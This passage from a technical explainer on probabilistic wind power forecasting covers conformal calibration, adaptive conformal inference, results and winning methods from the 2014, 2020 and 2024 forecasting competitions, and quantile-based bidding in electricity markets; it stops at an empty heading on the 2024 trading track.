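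Seasons can change the mix of weather without changing how the farm responds to it, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a remedy. If strong wind is twice as common now as in the data used for calibration, the forecaster gives past errors in strong wind twice the weight. This restores the intended coverage if the ratio is known, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it. Reweighting doesn't help when new turbines change the relationship between wind and power.

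### Conformalised quantile regression, step by step

Conformal prediction corrects intervals using their errors on data kept out of training. Its version for quantile models is conformalised quantile regression. The forecaster first trains the lower and upper quantiles as usual, then calculates a score for each held-out hour. For an interval from *l* to *u* and an output *y*, the score is

*s* = max(*l* − *y*, *y* − *u*).

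A positive score is the distance by which the output missed the interval. A negative score means the output was inside the interval, and the score's absolute value is the distance to the nearer end. The table shows nine held-out hours with 80% intervals for the imaginary farm.

| Interval | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 76 MW | 50 MW | −26 MW |
| 40 to 90 MW | 70 MW | −20 MW |
| 20 to 60 MW | 35 MW | −15 MW |
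| 15 to 50 MW | 22 MW | −7 MW |
| 0 to 12 MW | 3 MW | −3 MW |
| 30 to 85 MW | 83 MW | −2 MW |
| 10 to 40 MW | 44 MW | 4 MW |
| 55 to 95 MW | 49 MW | 6 MW |
| 5 to 30 MW | 39 MW | 9 MW |

Only six of the nine outputs are inside their intervals. For *n* held-out hours and a target coverage of 1 − α, the correction is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 6 MW. The forecaster extends every new interval by 6 MW at each end, so an interval from 18 to 76 MW becomes 12 to 82 MW. If the original intervals had been too wide, the eighth score would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed them.

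On a calm day, the same 6 MW correction turns an interval from 0 to 12 MW into one from −6 to 18 MW. Cutting the interval off at zero doesn't change its coverage. Jonkers and colleagues instead calculate errors on a logit scale, which keeps the corrected quantiles between zero and full capacity.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the held-out scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and in those cases the corrected interval contains the output. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α, and if no scores are tied, it is at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). The argument requires neither a correct model nor a particular distribution.

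The 80% coverage is an average over possible held-out samples as well as new hours. The coverage after a particular correction typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points with nine independent held-out hours, and by 1.3 points with 1,000.

The coverage is also an average over all weather, so the corrected intervals could cover 95% of outputs in light wind and 65% in strong wind. Most of the outputs they miss could also fall on one side, because the correction moves both ends equally. Jonkers and colleagues avoid this imbalance by correcting each quantile separately. For example, they add the 0.9 quantile of the held-out errors to the predicted 0.9 quantile.

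Wind data are not exchangeable, because errors persist from hour to hour, seasons differ and farms change. A correction calculated from a calm summer is therefore not guaranteed to give 80% coverage in winter. It can still work well in practice, but forecasters have to test it on later data to find out.

Besher and colleagues list several versions designed for wind power, including one that represents the changing wakes between turbines as a network. In the Belgian comparison, Bruninx and colleagues used 2023 for the correction and 2024 for testing. All their models were hardest to calibrate below cut-in speed, and next hardest above rated speed. They did not report results for the same quantiles without the correction, so its contribution there is unknown.

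### Conformal calibration in the Swedish regions

Jonkers and colleagues made that comparison for the four Swedish regions. They trained on one year and tested on the next, at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The coverage error in the table is the average gap between stated and observed coverage, in percentage points.

| Quantile model | Pinball loss before | Pinball loss after | Coverage error before | Coverage error after |
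|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 53.8 MW | 46.0 MW | 17.8 | 4.6 |
| Boosted trees | 51.8 MW | 45.9 MW | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| Quantile regression forest | 49.6 MW | 44.7 MW | 13.9 | 2.0 |

The correction reduced the pinball loss by 10 to 14%, far more than at most well-calibrated sites. The original quantiles were unusually overconfident because the quantile models used a neural network's point forecast as an input, and the network was much more accurate on its training data than on held-out data. The quantile models were therefore fitted to errors that were too small.

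Jonkers and colleagues also introduced split conformal distribution regression forests. They train a forest to predict the point forecast's errors, then run held-out hours through it and store each hour's error in the leaf it reaches in each tree. For a new hour, the method finds the matching leaf in every tree, averages the distributions of stored errors and adds the result to the point forecast. This gives a complete distribution that reflects the current weather, but the method does not yet have a proven coverage guarantee.

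According to the paper's summary, this method reduced the pinball loss by 5.89%. The reduction is from 46.68 MW, for an earlier system by other researchers, to 43.93 MW, so it includes the benefit of the new neural network. A corrected quantile regression forest using the same network had a slightly lower loss, 43.48 MW. It also had a smaller coverage error in the one-year test, 1.9 points compared with 3.5.

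### Separate corrections for light and strong wind

Somers tested conformal calibration at Kelmarsh and at Penmanshiel, a 28.7 MW farm in Scotland. The test used half-hourly data and included the delays that an operator would face. Somers calculated the correction from the latest 1,000 scores with known outcomes, which cover about three weeks, so that it could change with the seasons.

The correction brought the coverage of nearly all 90% intervals close to 90%. At Penmanshiel, coverage of the day-ahead intervals from boosted trees rose from 78% to 90%. Across six models, two farms and three horizons, the interval score improved or stayed the same in 30 of 36 cases and worsened by less than 0.3% in the others. Correcting coverage by several percentage points therefore changed the score very little.

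Coverage still differed widely between weather conditions, which the overall figure did not show. After the correction, day-ahead intervals from ARIMA, a standard time-series model, covered only 53% of outputs at Kelmarsh when the forecast wind was above 11 metres per second. Somers then calculated separate corrections for forecast winds of 0 to 5, 5 to 11 and above 11 metres per second, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. With them, coverage when strong wind was forecast was between 87% and 92% for every model, and the intervals were 2 to 4% narrower on average than with the single correction.

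Across all six models combined, the separate corrections reduced the energy outside the intervals by more than 40% when the actual wind was strong. Models such as ARIMA had the most room to improve, while the boosted trees already had coverage of 89% at Kelmarsh and 86% at Penmanshiel with the single correction when strong wind was forecast. Separate corrections changed their coverage to 88% and 90%.

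Splitting the data into groups leaves fewer scores for each correction, which makes the corrections noisier. In the Swedish data, one correction for all regions gave a lower loss than a separate correction for each region. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids fixed groups by giving more weight to past hours that resemble the current one.

Somers also looked at periods of strong wind for which the weather forecast had predicted moderate wind. Coverage there was only about 55%, whichever correction was used. But even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have low coverage in these periods, because they were selected for unexpectedly strong wind. The low coverage shows where the misses occur, but is not by itself evidence of miscalibration.

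### Updating after every outcome

Online methods adjust the intervals as outcomes arrive. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) describes a simple version that changes the correction directly. For a 90% interval and a step size η, each miss increases the correction by 0.9η and each hit reduces it by 0.1η, so nine hits offset one miss.

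Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) changes the target miss rate instead. If α is the intended rate and α*ₜ* is the rate used to build the current interval, the update is

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − *errₜ*),

where *errₜ* is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

Adding up all the updates over *T* steps gives

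observed miss rate − α = (α₁ − α*T*₊₁)/(γ*T*).

The working rate can't go far outside the range 0 to 1, because the method issues an unlimited interval below 0 and an empty one above 1, and the next update then pushes the rate back. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as *T* grows. With these settings, the observed miss rate after 8,760 hourly updates is within about one percentage point of 10%, whatever the weather or the farm does. The guarantee doesn't require exchangeable data, but it is weak, because a forecaster could also meet it by issuing 0 to 100 MW in nine hours out of ten and an empty interval in the tenth.

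Somers's results for the boosted trees at Kelmarsh show how much worse the intervals can get while coverage stays on target. Widths and scores are fractions of capacity.

| Method, 24 hours ahead | Coverage | Width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Latest 1,000 scores | 90% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| ACI, γ = 0.01 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| ACI, γ = 0.05 | 90% | 0.71 | 0.83 |

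With the larger step, ACI reached 90% coverage, but its intervals were 73% wider than those computed from the latest 1,000 scores. Delayed feedback is a likely cause. A day-ahead forecaster issues 48 half-hourly intervals before learning whether the first one contained the observed power, so ACI can move the working rate much too far before the effect of a change is known.

Online adjustment was more useful at short horizons. For each farm and model, Somers chose the adaptive method that performed best in hindsight and compared it with the correction from the latest 1,000 scores. The adaptive method improved the interval score by an average of 3.5% at 30 minutes and 1.2% at three hours, but made it 1.0% worse at 24 hours. An operator has to choose a method in advance, so the real gains would probably be smaller.

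Prediction intervals can also have good coverage over a long period but poor coverage on some days. In *Local Matters*, Sanchela and Anand (2026) show a neural network whose wind power intervals covered 90.2% of outputs over 1,000 steps, but only 54.7% in selected 24-hour windows. They picked those windows to illustrate the problem, so 54.7% is not typical, but daily coverage matters because operators plan by the day.

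ACI can leave such a day largely uncorrected. If 11 of 24 hourly outputs miss their intervals and γ is 0.01, the working rate takes the whole day to fall from 10% to 1.4%. Sanchela and Anand therefore changed the update to give more weight to past misses from periods of poor coverage. On nine energy datasets, this improved coverage within short windows compared with ACI and its variants.

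## Results of wind forecasting competitions

Researchers who test their own forecasting method usually choose the farms, test period and rival methods, and comparison with a weak method can make any method look good. In a competition, every team gets the same data and deadline and forecasts outcomes it can't see, and the organisers calculate the scores. The wind power competitions of 2014, 2020 and 2024 all used the pinball loss as their official score.

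Competitions compare whole forecasting systems. A team can win because it found better weather forecasts, corrected a faulty list of turbines or never missed a deadline. Teams don't normally enter the same system twice with different training losses, so a ranking can't isolate the effect of training on the pinball loss.

### The 2014 competition

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014) had separate tracks for electricity demand, prices, wind power and solar power. Hong, Pinson and colleagues report in *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (2016) that it attracted 581 participants from 61 countries. In the wind track, teams forecast hourly output about a month at a time, and their score was the pinball loss averaged over 99 quantile levels. Hatalis and colleagues later tested their smooth pinball network on the track's data from ten wind farms.

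To rank the teams, Hong (2014), who helped design the competition, calculated the percentage by which each team beat a benchmark in each of 12 evaluation weeks, instead of using the plain average loss. He gave the last week 12 times the weight of the first to favour teams that improved their methods during the competition, so the last four weeks made up 54% of a team's rating.

Mark Landry and three colleagues at Eigen Analytics won the wind track. *Probabilistic gradient boosting machines for GEFCom2014 wind forecasting* (Landry, Erlinger and colleagues, 2016) describes how they fitted boosted trees separately for each farm and quantile. Covering 99 levels at ten farms takes 990 models, but the team could automate the procedure because it was the same for all of them. They smoothed the most important input to allow for errors in the weather forecast. A second layer of models then used information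 from other farms with correlated output.

The other leading entries were more varied. *Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014* (Hong, 2015) lists them in order. The runners-up combined a quantile regression forest with other tree models. They then used isotonic regression to put the resulting probabilities in order, as Nagy, Barta and colleagues (2016) explain in *GEFCom2014*. The fourth-placed team, from C3 Energy and Carnegie Mellon University, used quantile regression on nonlinear functions of the inputs.

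Nearest-neighbour methods took third and fifth places. These methods find the past hours most similar to the hour being forecast and use the power outputs from those hours as the predictive distribution. Mangalova and Shesterneva (2016), in *K-nearest neighbors for GEFCom2014 probabilistic wind power forecasting*, compared hours by wind speed, wind direction and time of day. Zhang and Wang (2016), in *K-nearest neighbors and a kernel density estimator for GEFCom2014 probabilistic wind power*, also smoothed the neighbours' outputs into a continuous density.

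If a nearest-neighbour method forecasts the 0.9 quantile of the neighbours' outputs, that value minimises the pinball loss over those neighbours, as in a leaf of a boosted tree. The method doesn't need the pinball loss for training. Hatalis and colleagues report that most of the winning wind teams used off-the-shelf methods with heavy manual feature selection, so choosing good inputs was evidently a large part of the work.

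Researchers still use the GEFCom2014 data. *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2024) calls it an established benchmark and follows the competition's rules for the demand and price tracks. A good score is weaker evidence of forecasting skill now than it was in 2014, because anyone can look up the outcomes and adjust a model until it fits them.

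### The Swedish regions in 2020

The European Energy Market conference ran a competition in 2020 (EEM20) on the total wind output of Sweden's four electricity price regions. Teams forecast nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for every hour of the next day. They started with one year of training data and completed six tasks of two months each. After each task, the organisers released the actual output, which the teams could add to their training data. The final score was the average of a team's five best tasks.

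*Quantile Combination for the EEM20 Wind Power Forecasting Competition*, by Browell, Gilbert and colleagues, describes the entry that came second. The entry combined boosted trees with a generalised additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each input. Both models minimised the pinball loss. The trees did better in the middle of the distribution, and the additive model towards the tails. This is probably because a leaf of a tree could contain as few as 30 hours of data, with only about three above the 0.9 quantile, whereas a smooth curve draws on many more hours.

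Browell and colleagues therefore gave the two models a different weight at each level:

combined quantile = *w*(τ) × tree quantile + (1 − *w*(τ)) × additive quantile.

For each region and level, they tried a grid of weights and kept the one with the lowest pinball loss in cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the data left out of its training. The combination beat both models in all four regions. This comparison slightly favors the combination, because they chose the weights on the same cross-validated forecasts, but a single weight per level is unlikely to overfit much.

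The table gives the pinball loss, in megawatts, for the top three teams. The last column gives the loss for a blend of the top two teams' forecasts, which Browell and colleagues calculated after the competition, again with a weight for each level.

| Task | First | Second | Third | Blend of first and second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 66.7 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 52.6 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 49.5 |
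| 3 | 38.4 | 42.5 | 48.4 | 38.2 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 34.3 | 42.0 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 46.2 | 51.8 | 42.3 |
| 6 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 57.5 |
| Average of best five | 44.9 | 47.9 | 51.5 | 44.4 |

The blend would have won by only 1%, mostly because of the second task. It was worse than the winner's own forecast in the first and last tasks.

Data on installed capacity mattered more than the blend. Many new turbines came into operation during the competition, and the official list often showed them at full capacity before they had reached it. In the northernmost region, Browell and colleagues lowered the capacity figures by 5% on average, which reduced the pinball loss there by 10%. They gained nothing from the spread of the weather ensemble and used only the ensemble mean. The competition supplied wind forecasts at 10 metres above the ground, far below a turbine's hub, so the spread might be more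 useful with better wind data.

### Why combining quantiles works

The pinball loss is V-shaped, so the loss of an average forecast never exceeds the average of the separate forecasts' losses. Suppose two models forecast the imaginary 100 MW farm's 0.9 quantile as 70 and 86 MW, and the farm produces 80 MW. Their losses are 9 and 0.6 MW, which average 4.8 MW, while the average forecast, 78 MW, has a loss of 1.8 MW. If the farm produces 60 MW, both forecasts are too high. Their losses are 1.0 and 2.6 MW, and the average forecast's loss equals their average, 1.8 MW.

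Averaging therefore helps in the hours when the outcome falls between the two forecasts. This happens more often when the models make different errors, which is a reason to combine trees with smooth curves, or forecasts from different weather services. An equal-weighted combination is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the two models do on average. It can still do worse than the better model, as the Swedish blend did in three of the six tasks even with fitted weights.

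Stacking, a more flexible approach, uses the first models' forecasts as inputs to a second model. If the second model is a linear quantile regression, it can correct the quantiles as well as average them. For example, if the first models' intervals are too narrow, the second model for level 0.9 might learn to multiply the forecast 0.9 quantile by 1.2 and subtract 0.2 times the median. With a median of 45 MW, this would raise a 0.9 quantile of 76 MW to 82.2 MW.

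The second model should learn from forecasts for hours that the first models did not train on. Otherwise the errors in its training data are too small. This is why the quantiles of Jonkers and colleagues were so overconfident before their conformal correction. The input forecasts are also strongly correlated, so the fitted weights can be unstable. In solar forecasting, *Enhancing Solar Power Forecasting with Regularized Constrained Quantile Regression Averaging and Bootstrapping* (2025) constrains and regularises the weights when combining four forecasts.

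### The 2024 competition

The organisers of the 2014 and 2020 competitions held back outcomes that already existed. The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024 was live, so nobody could know the outcomes when the forecasts were due. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025) describe how they organised it and analyse the results in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*.

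Teams forecast the combined output of Hornsea 1, a 1.2 GW offshore wind farm, and about 2.4 GW of solar panels in the East of England. By 09:20 UTC each day, they had to submit the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 for every half hour of the following day, or 432 numbers. The scored period ran for 90 days, from 20 February to 19 May 2024. The organisers supplied weather forecasts from the German weather service's ICON-EU model and the American Global Forecast System (GFS), and teams could add any other data. A parallel track scored the revenue from trading the same energy.

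More than 170 teams registered and 66 submitted at least one forecast, but only 24 finished, including five student teams. Most of the teams that dropped out had started poorly. The table shows the five best teams' average pinball loss in megawatt-hours per half hour. A loss of 22 MWh per half hour corresponds to an average power of 44 MW.

| Team | Extra weather data | All hours | 8 am to 8 pm | 8 pm to 8 am |
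|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | Yes | 22.18 | 30.88 | 13.48 |
| UI BUD | No | 23.18 | 30.60 | 15.74 |
| Rnt | Yes | 24.64 | 31.93 | 17.35 |
| GEB | No | 25.16 | 33.32 | 16.99 |
| BridgeForCast | Yes | 25.34 | 33.30 | 17.38 |

The organisers' simple benchmark scored 53.58 MWh. Their more sophisticated reference system scored 25.38 MWh, which would have put it in sixth place.

Most of the leading teams and most of the others used gradient-boosted trees, combined several models, selected their inputs and tuned their settings, so these choices alone don't explain success. Browell and colleagues conclude that how teams implemented them mattered. For example, the top teams chose inputs using tests on validation data or measures of each input's importance, while lower-ranked teams relied on exploring the data beforehand.

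Running a system every day also created problems that do not arise in a study on archived data. Weather data sometimes arrived late. If a team missed a submission, the organisers used the benchmark forecast instead. One such day, at the benchmark's average loss, would have added about 0.3 MWh to a leading team's final score. BridgeForCast missed one day and finished 0.18 MWh behind GEB, which missed none, so it may have lost fourth place because of that day. ProbProfit submitted an extremely large value for one quantile in one half hour, which raised its average loss for the whole competition from 29.47 MWh to 2.6 billion MWh. Capping forecasts at the portfolio's capacity would have prevented this.

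### How the winning team made its forecasts

SVK used the two weather forecasts that the organisers supplied and a third, the MEPS ensemble from the Norwegian weather service. For each forecast, the team trained one model for wind and one for solar, six in all. Each model was a set of boosted trees, trained in CatBoost with a version of the pinball loss that covers all nine quantile levels at once. The inputs were the weather values at each grid point, the same values at earlier times, the changes between times, and the date and time of day. SVK tuned only the number of trees and left the other settings at their defaults.

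SVK then capped the wind quantiles at the capacity available after outages. For each half hour, the three wind models, one per weather source, each predicted nine quantiles, giving 27 numbers in total. SVK stacked the models by fitting a separate linear quantile regression for each of the nine final levels, with all 27 numbers as inputs. It did the same for solar. When one weather source was missing, SVK filled the gap with predictions from the available models.

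Finally, SVK added the wind and solar quantiles level by level. As with two wind farms, simple addition overstates the uncertainty of the total unless both outputs rise and fall together. SVK therefore adjusted for the correlation between wind and solar, but this helped very little in its tests. One reason could be that a single source often accounts for most of the uncertainty, and there is no solar output at night.

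*The HEFTCom2024 winning model* (Olauson, Viotti and Huss, 2026) attributes SVK's success to separate wind and solar models, three weather datasets, a full set of submissions and effective handling of a cable fault at Hornsea 1. None of these depends on the loss function. On data from 2023, adding the Norwegian forecasts reduced SVK's pinball loss by 8%. If the gain was the same in the competition, SVK would have scored about 24.1 MWh without the Norwegian forecasts and finished behind UI BUD, which used only the weather data supplied.

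The fourth-placed team, GEB, built a similar system. As Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*, the team used a different tree package, LightGBM, and trained a separate wind model for each of 101 quantile levels and each of the two weather sources. It then used quantile regression to combine the two sources at each level. Having so many levels gave GEB nearly complete distributions for wind and solar, which it combined by convolution. This method calculates the probability of each possible total from all the pairs of wind and solar output that add up to it. In its basic form, convolution assumes that wind and solar output are independent.

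### The biased runner-up

Reliability diagrams show that most of the top five teams were well calibrated, but UI BUD had a substantial bias. Its quantiles were consistently too high, as were those of several other teams, especially at night. UI BUD still finished only 1 MWh behind the winner and had the lowest daytime loss of any team.

A bias can be obvious in a reliability diagram and still raise the pinball loss only slightly. If output follows a normal distribution and a forecaster places all nine quantiles 0.3 standard deviations too high, output will fall at or below the forecast median 62% of the time instead of 50%, and at or below the 0.1 quantile 16% of the time instead of 10%. The expected pinball loss rises by 4.5%, which happens to equal the gap between UI BUD and SVK. Slightly better resolution can easily offset that increase.

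Browell and colleagues say that teams can trade calibration for sharpness when they aim to minimise the pinball loss. The 2020 paper on the Swedish regions warns that sacrificing reliability may help win a competition but would be undesirable when the forecasts guide real decisions. But the loss is proper, so a team can't expect to lower its loss by shifting quantiles it believes are right. UI BUD's bias was probably a fault rather than a tactic, and removing it would have lowered the team's loss.

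Between 8 pm and 8 am, UI BUD's loss was 17% higher than SVK's, while during the day it was 1% lower. SVK's entire lead therefore came from the night hours, when Hornsea 1 produced nearly all the output. These hours include some solar output, because by mid-May the sun rises over eastern England at about 4 am UTC. Still, the over-forecasting at night suggests that the wind forecasts were too high, and Browell and colleagues suggest the cable fault as a possible cause.

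### The cable fault and negative prices

A fault in the cable that carries Hornsea 1's power to shore limited the farm's output from 19 January 2024 until after the competition ended. The operator reported the fault publicly, as European market rules require, but neither the organisers nor the teams were watching those reports. They found out after the competition had started on 1 February, so the organisers restarted it on 20 February. By 20 May, the public reporting system contained 64 messages about the farm's export limit.

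The training data contained no similar period, so a model trained on it would forecast far too much power in strong wind. Teams that forecast wind separately could cap their wind quantiles at the available capacity. For example, if the available capacity was 800 MW and the median forecast was 1,000 MW, they lowered the median to 800 MW. GEB found that actual output usually peaked below the reported capacity, so it set its cap at a fraction of that capacity, tuned for each quantile on recent data.

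The correction was harder for teams that forecast wind and solar output as a single total. A total of 1,500 MW could mean 1,000 MW of wind and 500 MW of solar, which is impossible under an 800 MW limit on wind, or 700 MW of wind and 800 MW of solar, which is possible. Nine of the top ten teams forecast the two sources separately. The organisers' simple benchmark did so badly because it did not account for the fault, so beating it by more than half is less impressive than it sounds.

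Many teams were still adapting to an unusual event in the first weeks, so the final ranking partly measures how quickly they adapted. BridgeForCast was 13th after one month and finished fifth, although it had the lowest loss of all teams over the last two months. An operator choosing a system for the next five years might care more about the later results.

Negative prices caused a different kind of error. On 23 March, Hornsea 1 produced nothing for seven hours because the wholesale price was below zero and generating would have cost the farm money. No team predicted this. Similar events followed on 6, 7 and 13 April. Negative prices affected 37 hours in total, only 1.7% of the competition, which is too little to explain a large bias, but the pinball loss in those hours was high. If all of a team's quantiles were near 400 MWh of wind output per half hour, the shutdown on 23 March alone added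 about 0.65 MWh to its average pinball loss over the three months.

No team reported any method for handling negative prices. Weather forecasts alone can't predict these shutdowns, so a model would also need an electricity price forecast. Even then, warning of an unlikely shutdown would improve the score little, because the score includes no quantile below 0.1. If the chance of a shutdown on a windy night is 15%, the correct 0.1 quantile is zero. If the chance is 5%, it is the value that would otherwise be the 0.053 quantile, which may be only slightly lower than the 0.1 quantile without the shutdown risk.

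### Third place without trees

Rnt finished third without using decision trees. The team used its own AI weather models, which took in measurements from weather stations, radar and satellites, as well as the starting conditions of conventional weather forecasts. It extended an existing model design to predict sunlight and to forecast a day ahead. Rnt fed the models' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the weather inside the models) into other neural networks that forecast wind and solar output, rather than using only predicted variables such as wind speed.

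Rnt's loss was 11% higher than SVK's, and 29% higher at night. Rnt still beat every tree-based team other than SVK and UI BUD. The teams it beat included GEB, which relied on conventional weather forecasts. The result doesn't show whether neural networks are better or worse than trees at turning weather into power, because Rnt also used different weather data. Feeding Rnt's embeddings to boosted trees would help to separate the two effects.

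### Open data since 2024

The organisers have published the 2024 competition's weather forecasts, output data, electricity prices and the teams' submissions. Researchers can use these to compare a new method with the forecasts of 66 teams and to test combinations of those forecasts. However, they already know the outcomes and the cable fault, which the teams did not know about when they designed their systems.

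Continuous platforms could avoid this problem because they collect forecasts of days that haven't happened yet. Browell and colleagues point to Predico, a collaborative forecasting platform run by the grid operator Elia, as one of several new schemes that evaluate or pay for energy forecasts. Such a platform could also cover all four seasons, whereas the 2024 competition covered only the end of winter and most of spring at a single wind farm.

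## What quantile forecasts are worth in electricity trading

The forecasting track of the 2024 competition gave a 10 MWh error the same weight whatever the price of electricity. For a producer, the cost of that error depends on prices at the time and on the market's rules. Under some rules, the most profitable amount to sell is a quantile of the forecast, while under others the producer needs only the mean, or hardly needs the wind forecast at all.

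### When the best bid is a quantile

A wind producer sells a fixed amount of energy in the day-ahead market. It later settles with the grid operator for any difference between that amount and its actual output, which is called imbalance settlement. Under two-price settlement, the producer sells any surplus at or below the day-ahead price and buys any shortfall at or above it.

Let *p* be the day-ahead price, *q* the amount sold and *y* the output. Suppose each megawatt-hour of surplus earns *a* less than the day-ahead price, and each megawatt-hour of shortfall costs *c* more. The producer's revenue is then

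*py* − *a*(*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*, and

*py* − *c*(*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*.

The term *py* is the revenue from a perfect forecast, and the bid can't change it. The rest is the imbalance cost, which equals *a* + *c* times the pinball loss at level

τ = *a*/(*a* + *c*).

The bid with the lowest expected cost is the quantile whose level equals the surplus cost divided by the sum of the surplus and shortfall costs. If a surplus costs £5/MWh and a shortfall £15/MWh, the level is 5/20 = 0.25, so the producer sells an amount that its output should exceed three times out of four.

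The imaginary 100 MW farm has forecast quantiles of 18, 45 and 76 MW at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Linear interpolation between these points, using 0 and 100 MW as the endpoints, gives 28.1 MW at level 0.25. The table shows the expected result of four bids for one hour.

| Bid | Expected shortfall | Expected surplus | Expected imbalance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 MWh | 0.9 MWh | 29.4 MWh | £161 |
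| 28.1 MWh | 2.7 MWh | 21.0 MWh | £145 |
| 45 MWh | 9.0 MWh | 10.5 MWh | £188 |
| 76 MWh | 30.7 MWh | 1.2 MWh | £467 |

Bidding the 0.25 quantile instead of the median saves £42, or 22% of the imbalance cost. At a day-ahead price of £60/MWh, the farm's expected output is worth £2,790, so the saving is only 1.5% of revenue. The imbalance cost is also nearly flat around its minimum, like the pinball loss, so a bid 5 MWh above or below the best one adds less than £4.

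Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis, 2007) applies it to wind and argues that predictive distributions could raise revenue beyond what better point forecasts achieve.

### Uncertain imbalance costs

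A trader doesn't know the costs of a surplus and a shortfall when bidding. Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson (2013), in *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that the trader can use the expected costs in the formula if the costs don't depend on the farm's own imbalance. In the Nordic market they studied, a producer paid a penalty only if its imbalance added to that of the whole system. Each expected cost was therefore the probability of a penalty times its average size. For example, a 50% chance of losing £10/MWh on a surplus gives an expected cost of £5/MWh, and a 30% chance of losing £50/MWh on a shortfall gives £15/MWh.

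Zugno and colleagues simulated this strategy for a wind producer in eastern Denmark from March to December 2008. Quantile bids reduced imbalance costs by 11% compared with bidding the point forecast. When the researchers kept each bid within 20% of the point forecast, the reduction was nearly 25%.

The restriction helped because the price forecasts often made a penalty in one direction look far more likely than in the other. The formula then gave a quantile level close to 0 or 1, and the producer sold almost nothing or almost its full capacity. If the forecast had the direction wrong, the producer lost a lot of money.

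Imbalance costs were about 4% of revenue, so the 25% reduction raised revenue by only about 1%. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because the simulation used forecasts of the system's imbalance direction made one hour ahead, long after the day-ahead market had closed.

### One price for both directions

Several European markets have since moved to one-price settlement, as Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi (2026) describe in *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* Surpluses and shortfalls then have the same imbalance price, *b*, which can be above or below the day-ahead price. Revenue becomes

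*pq* + *b*(*y* − *q*) = *by* + (*p* − *b*)*q*.

A surplus now costs *p* − *b* and a shortfall *b* − *p*. These costs add up to zero, so the quantile formula divides by zero. If the bid *q* doesn't affect prices, expected revenue is linear in *q*. The producer can then maximise it without a wind forecast, by selling full capacity when the expected day-ahead price is higher than the expected imbalance price and nothing when it is lower.

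Suppose the day-ahead price is £60/MWh and the expected imbalance price is £55. The 100 MW farm should then sell 100 MWh, even though its median forecast is 45 MWh. If it produces 45 MWh, it buys back 55 MWh at £55 and makes £275 more than if it had sold 45 MWh. But if the imbalance price jumps to £200, it makes £7,700 less.

In the western Danish prices that Heiser and colleagues studied, the day-ahead price exceeded the imbalance price by a median of €16.7/MWh, but the mean difference was −€3.3/MWh because of rare, very high imbalance prices. Overselling made money in most periods but lost money on average. A trader who relied on a median forecast of the price difference could easily bid in the wrong direction.

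A large farm can also move the imbalance price against itself, because that price depends on the reserves the grid operator activates to balance the system. *Every minute counts* (2026) explains that the final price is known only after the settlement period, and that Belgium has changed its formula several times, so past prices are a less reliable guide to future ones.

*Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for a Belgian offshore farm in the first half of 2024. The study used the grid operator's record of reserve offers to recalculate the imbalance price after each bid. All-or-nothing bidding was the most profitable strategy when historical prices were held fixed, but it lost money over the period once its effect on the price was included. The farm's capacity was over 100 MW,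 while the system's imbalance was between −100 and 100 MW about 58% of the time, so one extreme bid could reverse the direction of the imbalance.

Their alternative limits the expected squared imbalance to a chosen value α. The best bid is then

mean output ± √(α − variance of output),

within the limits of zero and full capacity. The sign is plus if the trader expects the day-ahead price to be higher, and minus otherwise. This brings the uncertainty of the wind forecast back into the decision. If the trader accepts a typical imbalance of 25 MWh (α = 625) and the forecast's standard deviation is 15 MWh, the bid can differ from the mean by 20 MWh. With a standard deviation of 24 MWh, it can differ by only 7 MWh.

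Bidding with a moderate limit earned more than bidding the point forecast, even after accounting for the effect on prices. But Bruninx and colleagues used the actual prices to choose the direction each time, so a trader who had only price forecasts would earn less.

Heiser and colleagues' method sells the forecast output unless a classifier predicts with confidence which price will be higher. In that case, a linear rule sets how far to move the bid. They tested the method on a 7.2 MW wind farm with data from April 2025 to February 2026. With an electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen, mean profit in western Denmark was 7% higher than from selling the forecast output, but the average result in the worst 5% of hours was 19% worse.

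The classifier chose the right direction in only about half of the hours in which the bid moved. The method still made money because it gained about €213 in an average correct hour and lost about €133 in an average wrong one. The test assumed that the electrolyser was run with perfect foresight of the imbalance price and wind output. Without an electrolyser, the weekly gains were much smaller, and in one week the method lost nearly all the profit that simple bidding would have made.

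### The trading track of the 2024 competition

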